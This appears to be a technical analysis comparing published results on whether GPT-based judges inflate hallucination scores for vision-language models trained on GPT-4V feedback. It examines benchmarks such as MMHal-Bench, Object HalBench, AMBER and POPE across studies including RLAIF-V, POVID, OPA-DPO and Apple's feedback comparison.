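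Errors like the red kettle are common. In *RLHF-V*, annotators found some hallucination in 55.5% of the trained student's responses but an object hallucination in only 21.9%. About 60% of its flawed responses therefore contained no object error that CHAIR could detect. The student also did slightly better than GPT-4V on Object HalBench (12.2% against 13.6%), but annotators found hallucinations in more of its responses than GPT-4V's (55.5% against 45.9%).

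The list of objects is limited too. Object HalBench uses photographs from COCO, whose annotations cover 80 kinds of object, such as cats and cups. Kettles are not included, so an invented kettle would go uncounted.

A student can also improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. Lim and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on increasing amounts of their self-corrected data. Increasing the data from 600 to 10,900 pairs cut the share of captions with an absent object from 38.6% to 10.6%, but AMBER's Cover also fell, from 48.3% to 37.8%. In the last step, from 8,100 to 10,900 pairs, the CHAIR score stopped improving while Cover kept falling. Amirloo and colleagues also found CHAIR scores noisy, and recommend always reporting them with recall, the share of the objects present that a caption mentions.

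Yes/no questions prevent a student model from hedging or writing at length, but their answer keys contain mistakes. Amirloo and colleagues checked 100 questions that their models had got wrong on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. In about 20 cases the official answer was wrong or debatable, for example because the annotations distinguish cars from trucks.

Papers can report different gains for the same model even when the questions are fixed. On AMBER's yes/no questions, *RLAIF-V* reports an accuracy of 73.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82.9% for POVID, which started from it. When Lim and colleagues tested the same two models, they got 78.8% and 78.4%. POVID therefore gained 9.4 points in one paper and lost 0.4 in the other, although no language model judged the answers in either.

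### Silkie's gain under GPT-4 and under people

The main table of *RLAIF-V* gives hallucination rates from both GPT-4 and people for several students and their base models. GPT-4 scored the 96 MMHal-Bench answers, and people labelled the 146 responses in MHumanEval. The last column is the gain GPT-4 found minus the gain people found. This is the same calculation as for inflation, with people in place of the unrelated judge.

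| Student | Labeller | Rate under GPT-4 | Rate under people | GPT-4's gain minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | GPT-4V | 38.5% → 32.3% | 61.0% → 54.1% | −0.7 points |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT | 63.5% → 32.3% | 67.1% → 44.5% | +8.6 points |
| RLAIF-V 12B | its own base model | 36.5% → 32.3% | 52.7% → 35.6% | −12.9 points |
| POVID | GPT-4V | 63.5% → 56.2% | 67.1% → 67.8% | +8.0 points |

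Silkie is the student most likely to have picked up GPT-4V's style. Its gain was 6.2 points when GPT-4 scored it and 6.9 when people did. If GPT-4 were inflating Silkie's gain, GPT-4's figure should be higher. GPT-4's figure exceeds the human one by the most for RLAIF-V 7B, a student whose pairs no GPT model labelled.

This is encouraging for Silkie but not conclusive, partly because the first three students in the table started from different base models. Silkie started from Qwen-VL-Chat, RLAIF-V 7B from LLaVA-1.5 and RLAIF-V 12B from OmniLMM. A judge may be more accurate on one base model's answers than on another's, and that difference would appear in the last column whoever labelled the training data.

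GPT-4 may have been lenient with Qwen-VL-Chat, Silkie's base model, before any training on GPT-4V's labels. *RLHF-V* gives human verdicts on the 96 MMHal-Bench questions alone. People found hallucinations in 52.1% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers, while GPT-4 found them in 38.5%, which is 13 fewer answers. For the RLHF-V student, the two figures were almost the same, at 52.1% from people and 51.0% from GPT-4. The two papers may also have sampled different answers from Qwen-VL-Chat, since their Object HalBench rates for it differ by 3.4 points.

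The question sets also overlap but aren't identical, because people judged 50 long descriptions that GPT-4 never scored. These descriptions matter a great deal for Silkie. The percentages correspond to 89 flawed responses out of 146 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 79 for Silkie, ten fewer. Of Qwen-VL-Chat's 89, 50 were answers to the MMHal-Bench questions and 39 were descriptions. The published figures don't include this split for Silkie.

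People would have found a gain on the MMHal-Bench questions of anywhere from zero, if all ten improvements were on the descriptions, to 10.4 points, if all ten were on the questions. GPT-4's 6.2-point gain would be entirely inflation in the first case and well below the human figure in the second. On Object HalBench, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat to 27.1% for Silkie. A similar drop across the 50 descriptions would account for six or seven of the ten improvements, leaving three or four on the questions, compared with six by GPT-4's scoring. This estimate is rough because a description that no longer mentions an absent object may still contain some other error.

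The same arithmetic helps to explain the 12B student's results. People marked 25 fewer responses as flawed out of 146, while GPT-4 marked only four fewer out of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers. Their scores on those 96 could still agree completely if the other 21 improvements were all in descriptions, which is possible for a method that sharply reduced invented objects in captions. Agreement is less plausible for the 7B student. GPT-4 marked 30 fewer MMHal-Bench answers as flawed, and people marked 33 fewer responses overall, so agreement would leave only three improved descriptions out of 50. Yet the share of this student's captions with an absent object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. People probably found less improvement than GPT-4 did on the questions they both scored.

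Chance is also a problem. Silkie's gain under GPT-4 is six answers, from 37 flawed to 31. If the verdict improved on 16 questions and got worse on 10, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to 17 points. The human figure is nearly as uncertain, so comparing the two could easily miss an inflation of 5 points, which is most of the reported gain.

The human verdicts may also come from different rounds of labelling. *RLHF-V* already reports Qwen-VL-Chat's rate of 61.0%, and its rates for three other models also match those in the later paper, but Silkie's rate appears only in the later paper. If so, any difference in strictness between the earlier and later annotators is part of the 6.9-point difference.

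### POVID and a base model in common

The POVID result is much stronger evidence against the GPT judge. GPT-4 found seven fewer hallucinated answers from POVID than from the base model, while people found one more. The *RLAIF-V* table lists POVID's feedback as rule-based, but its labeller was GPT-4V. Taken alone, the row suggests that the whole gain is inflation.

POVID and RLAIF-V 7B both started from LLaVA-1.5, which allows the control-student comparison with people in place of the unrelated judge. The gain is larger when GPT-4 scores the answers than when people do, by 8.0 points for POVID and 8.6 for RLAIF-V 7B, so the estimated effect of POVID's GPT labels is −0.6 points. The two differences are probably similar because the models share a base model. If GPT-4 wrongly flagged several of LLaVA-1.5's answers, it would inflate both GPT-4-scored gains equally.

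The control is imperfect because LLaVA-NeXT, which labelled the 7B student's data, is also linked to GPT text. The two students' true gains also appear to differ by more than 20 points, and with a gap that large, ordinary judge errors could shift the estimate by several points.

HA-DPO, another student from the same base, also used a proprietary model to build its training pairs. Its gain was 3.1 points when scored by GPT-4 and 13.7 when scored by people, so GPT-4 understated the improvement by 10.6 points. With gaps of +8.0 and −10.6 for two students of this kind, the figures are unstable and give no consistent evidence that GPT-4 favours such students.

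### More helpful without being more accurate

One Silkie result better fits the worry about GPT-4V's preferences. On RefoMB, which compares each response with GPT-4V's, the win rate on hallucination fell from 40.9% for the base model to 38.9% for Silkie, while the overall win rate rose from 17.7% to 21.2%.

That is possible because VLFeedback's labels reward helpfulness as well as faithfulness. However, the hallucination result depends on 99 instructions, so a change of 2 points is about two comparisons. RefoMB is a better-informed check on Silkie, but it is not independent because its judge is also a GPT model.

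Silkie's gain over its base model on MMHal-Bench differs between two papers. The VLFeedback study reports a rise of 0.13, while the *RLAIF-V* table shows a rise of 0.43, from 2.76 to 3.19, on the same 96 questions. A difference that large is a good reason to look at Object HalBench and the human verdicts, which both show an improvement.

### A high rating with a poor object count

The results table in Lim and colleagues, which compares students trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, appears to show a clear case of inflation. One student, oDPO, uses object masks to focus training on particular objects, and the table lists GPT-4V as its source of feedback. SENTINEL and AVES-DPO learned from the student's own responses.

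| Student | Feedback | MMHal-Bench rating | Captions with an absent object | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | none | 2.22 | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| oDPO | GPT-4V | 2.50 | 34.3% | 53.4% |
| SENTINEL | the student | 2.04 | 12.6% | 43.7% |
| AVES-DPO | the student, with open checking models | 2.35 | 12.2% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | people | 2.06 | 53.6% | 52.3% |

GPT-4 gave oDPO the highest rating and rated SENTINEL below the untrained base model, although oDPO's captions mention absent objects nearly three times as often as SENTINEL's. A judge that favoured models trained on GPT-4V's output would produce this pattern.

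A judge that rewarded fuller answers would also produce this result. MMHal-Bench ratings depend on informativeness as well as hallucination, and oDPO mentions 53.4% of the annotated objects, compared with SENTINEL's 43.7%. However, students with low object coverage don't consistently get low ratings. AVES-DPO covers even less than SENTINEL but scores 0.31 higher, while LLaVA-RLHF covers almost as much as oDPO but scores 0.44 lower. Across all nine 7-billion-parameter models in the full table, the correlation between coverage and rating is only about 0.2.

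The ratings by question type support the same conclusion. SENTINEL scored 0.58 below the base model on holistic descriptions, where coverage should matter most, and 1.25 below it on counting questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Each type makes up one-eighth of the benchmark, so counting lowered SENTINEL's overall rating by about 0.16 and descriptions lowered it by about 0.07. Coverage probably explains part of its low score, but not most of it.

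Favouritism is not the only possible explanation, because the rows come from different papers. Lim and colleagues tested the base model, SENTINEL, AVES-DPO and LLaVA-RLHF themselves, but copied oDPO's results from the paper that introduced it. The base model's rating varies by about 0.4 between papers, nearly as much as the 0.46 gap between oDPO and SENTINEL. oDPO's gain over the base model is unknown without a base-model rating from the same source as oDPO's 2.50.

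SENTINEL's loss also seems to depend on the model and the judge. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.18 above its base model, while the smaller one scored 0.18 below. The smaller version's loss became a gain when GPT-4o judged with the image, which suggests that the earlier judge's missing information hurt SENTINEL's score more than any bias toward models trained on GPT-4V's output.

Object counts also need to be checked on a second benchmark. When Lim and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on GPT-4V's corrections, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell by 13 points on Object HalBench but by only 0.8 points on AMBER, from 32.5% to 31.7%. The training images and Object HalBench's images both came from COCO, so some of the larger improvement may be specific to that kind of image.

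### OPA-DPO: fewer errors and fewer objects

OPA-DPO is a stronger test because its student model trained directly on GPT-4V's revisions. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored OPA-DPO, its base model and RLAIF-V under the same conditions. The judge for MMHal-Bench was GPT-4o with access to the image.

They combined accuracy and completeness into one figure, the object F1 score. For AMBER, it is the harmonic mean of Cover and the share of mentioned objects that are really there:

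$$F_1 = \frac{2\,(1-\text{CHAIR})\,\text{Cover}}{(1-\text{CHAIR}) + \text{Cover}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a student model that mentions few objects scores low even if it is right about nearly all of them.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OPA-DPO | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench rating | 1.90 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Object HalBench, captions with an absent object | 51.4% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
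| Object HalBench, object F1 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| AMBER Cover | 50.0% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| AMBER object F1 | 65.0 | 61.8 | 65.8 |

OPA-DPO's rating rose by 0.88, but its object F1 fell on both benchmarks. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were in the image rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, while Cover fell from 50.0% to 45.2%. The two changes were almost equal in size, but F1 depends more on the lower figure, Cover, so it dropped by 3.2 points.

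OPA-DPO's captions mention absent objects far less often than the base model's, which is consistent with the judge's higher rating. F1 fell because the captions also leave out more of the objects that are present. Liu and colleagues argue that omitting an object is itself a kind of hallucination, because it implies that the object isn't there, but under the definition used for MMHal-Bench, omission is a separate fault. Someone choosing a model to describe scenes for a blind user might care about both faults, and the hallucination rate doesn't measure omissions.

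OPA-DPO mentioned the fewest objects of any student but got the highest rating, which also weakens the idea that GPT judges mainly reward coverage. RLAIF-V is a rough control because it started from the same base model and its dataset included all of OPA-DPO's original training data. GPT-4o rated OPA-DPO 0.24 higher than RLAIF-V. OPA-DPO also hallucinated less by both object counts, though by only 3 points on Object HalBench and less than 1 on AMBER, so some of the 0.24 probably reflects a real reduction in hallucination. Neither count covers colours, positions or numbers, so the rest could reflect real improvements in those details or GPT-4V's phrasing.

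Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the objects for Object HalBench, so a GPT model had some influence on those scores. No model judges AMBER's descriptions, and the same pattern of fewer false objects and lower coverage appears on both benchmarks.

### Apple's comparison on one base model

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple ran the cleanest comparison of feedback sources. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on several published datasets, first at full size and then on random samples of 5,000 pairs. The equal-sized runs compare the feedback sources more fairly because no dataset has the advantage of being larger.

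| Feedback, 5,000 pairs | Rating, text-only GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-4o with image | POPE | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base) | 2.95 | 2.75 | 86.4 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, ranked by GPT-4V | 2.92 | 3.00 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| POVID, errors inserted by GPT-4V | 2.93 | 2.93 | 88.2 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, corrected by people | 3.25 | 3.35 | 84.4 | 64.7 |

Both GPT judges gave their highest rating to the student trained on human corrections. If the judges favour students trained on GPT-4V's labels, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever the human corrections added. The two students trained on GPT labels gained nothing when text-only GPT-4 scored them and about 0.2 when GPT-4o did.

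The human-labelled student also fell below the base model on POPE and recall, although its rating rose. OPA-DPO's object F1 fell in the same way, but no GPT model labelled the student's data, so the disagreement between the judge's rating and the rule-based scores can't be taken as a sign of circularity. A likelier reason here is that the student became more cautious and mentioned less.

A stronger hint of favouritism appears on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, which uses GPT-4 to score how helpful a response is. After training on all 80,000 VLFeedback examples, the student's score rose from 80.9 to 90.6, above the 88.4 of the untrained 34-billion-parameter model in the same series. The same student's POPE score fell from 86.4 to 81.8 and its recall from 68.1 to 66.7. The student trained on human corrections lost about 10 points on LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4V had rated VLFeedback's responses partly for helpfulness,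 so the student trained on them may really have become more helpful. But if a GPT judge does favour the kind of response GPT-4V rates highly, the effect seems more likely to appear in scores for general helpfulness than in hallucination scores.

Other features of the data changed the ratings more than the labeller's identity did. Amirloo and colleagues kept VLFeedback's preferred responses but replaced each rejected response with a copy of the preferred one into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. The text-only rating rose from 2.92 to 3.39, and the rating with the image rose from 3.00 to 3.33. GPT models were involved in both versions. The gain came from training the student on pairs that differed mainly in the inserted error, so researchers who compare two labellers while also changing the kind of pair can easily attribute the result to the wrong cause.

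A related experiment changed only the source of the rejected responses. It used 5,000 of POVID's prompts and preferred answers, but the student generated the rejected versions itself with most of the image hidden, so that it had to guess. This student did better than the one trained on GPT-4V's inserted errors on POPE (88.8 against 88.2) and recall (75.6 against 71.8). Both GPT judges rated it lower, by 0.32 for the judge without the image and 0.22 for the judge with it.

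That looks like favouritism towards the GPT-labelled student, but imitation can't be the reason, since DPO taught that student to avoid GPT-4V's inserted text. The GPT judges may have found more errors from the student with higher recall, because it mentions more objects and any extra claim could be wrong.

### When only the writer of the preferred response changes

Comparing two of Apple's students comes closest to isolating the effect of GPT-4V's writing. Both started from LLaVA-1.6-7B and trained on 5,000 preference pairs with prompts from the same collection. For both, GPT-4 made the rejected responses by inserting errors into the preferred ones. GPT-4V wrote the preferred responses for one student, and the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote them for the other.

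| Writer of the preferred responses | Rating, text-only GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-4o with image | POPE | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 3.30 | 3.02 | 86.8 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.03 | 3.01 | 87.5 | 70.1 |

Text-only GPT-4 rated the student that learned from GPT-4V 0.27 higher than the one that learned from LLaVA. GPT-4o, which saw the image, rated the two almost equally, and both rule-based measures slightly favoured LLaVA's student. One would expect this if GPT-4V's writing style made a judge that couldn't check false claims more likely to accept them. Because the preferred responses had different authors, an effect of style is more plausible here than in the comparison of whole datasets.

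But a difference of 0.27 is about 26 rating points over 96 answers, or roughly nine changed verdicts, and could be due to chance. Amirloo and colleagues also tried many training settings and reported the best result for each method, which can make two roughly equal students look further apart than they are.

The LLaVA-taught student was also influenced by GPT models, because LLaVA-1.5 was trained on GPT-written data and GPT-4V had ranked the chosen LLaVA responses best among the candidates for each prompt. If this student also picked up some of the traits GPT-4 favors, the 0.27 understates the effect. The comparison would also miss any preference the two judges share, since both are GPT models. Human labels on both students' answers would show whether the extra 0.27 reflected fewer hallucinations.
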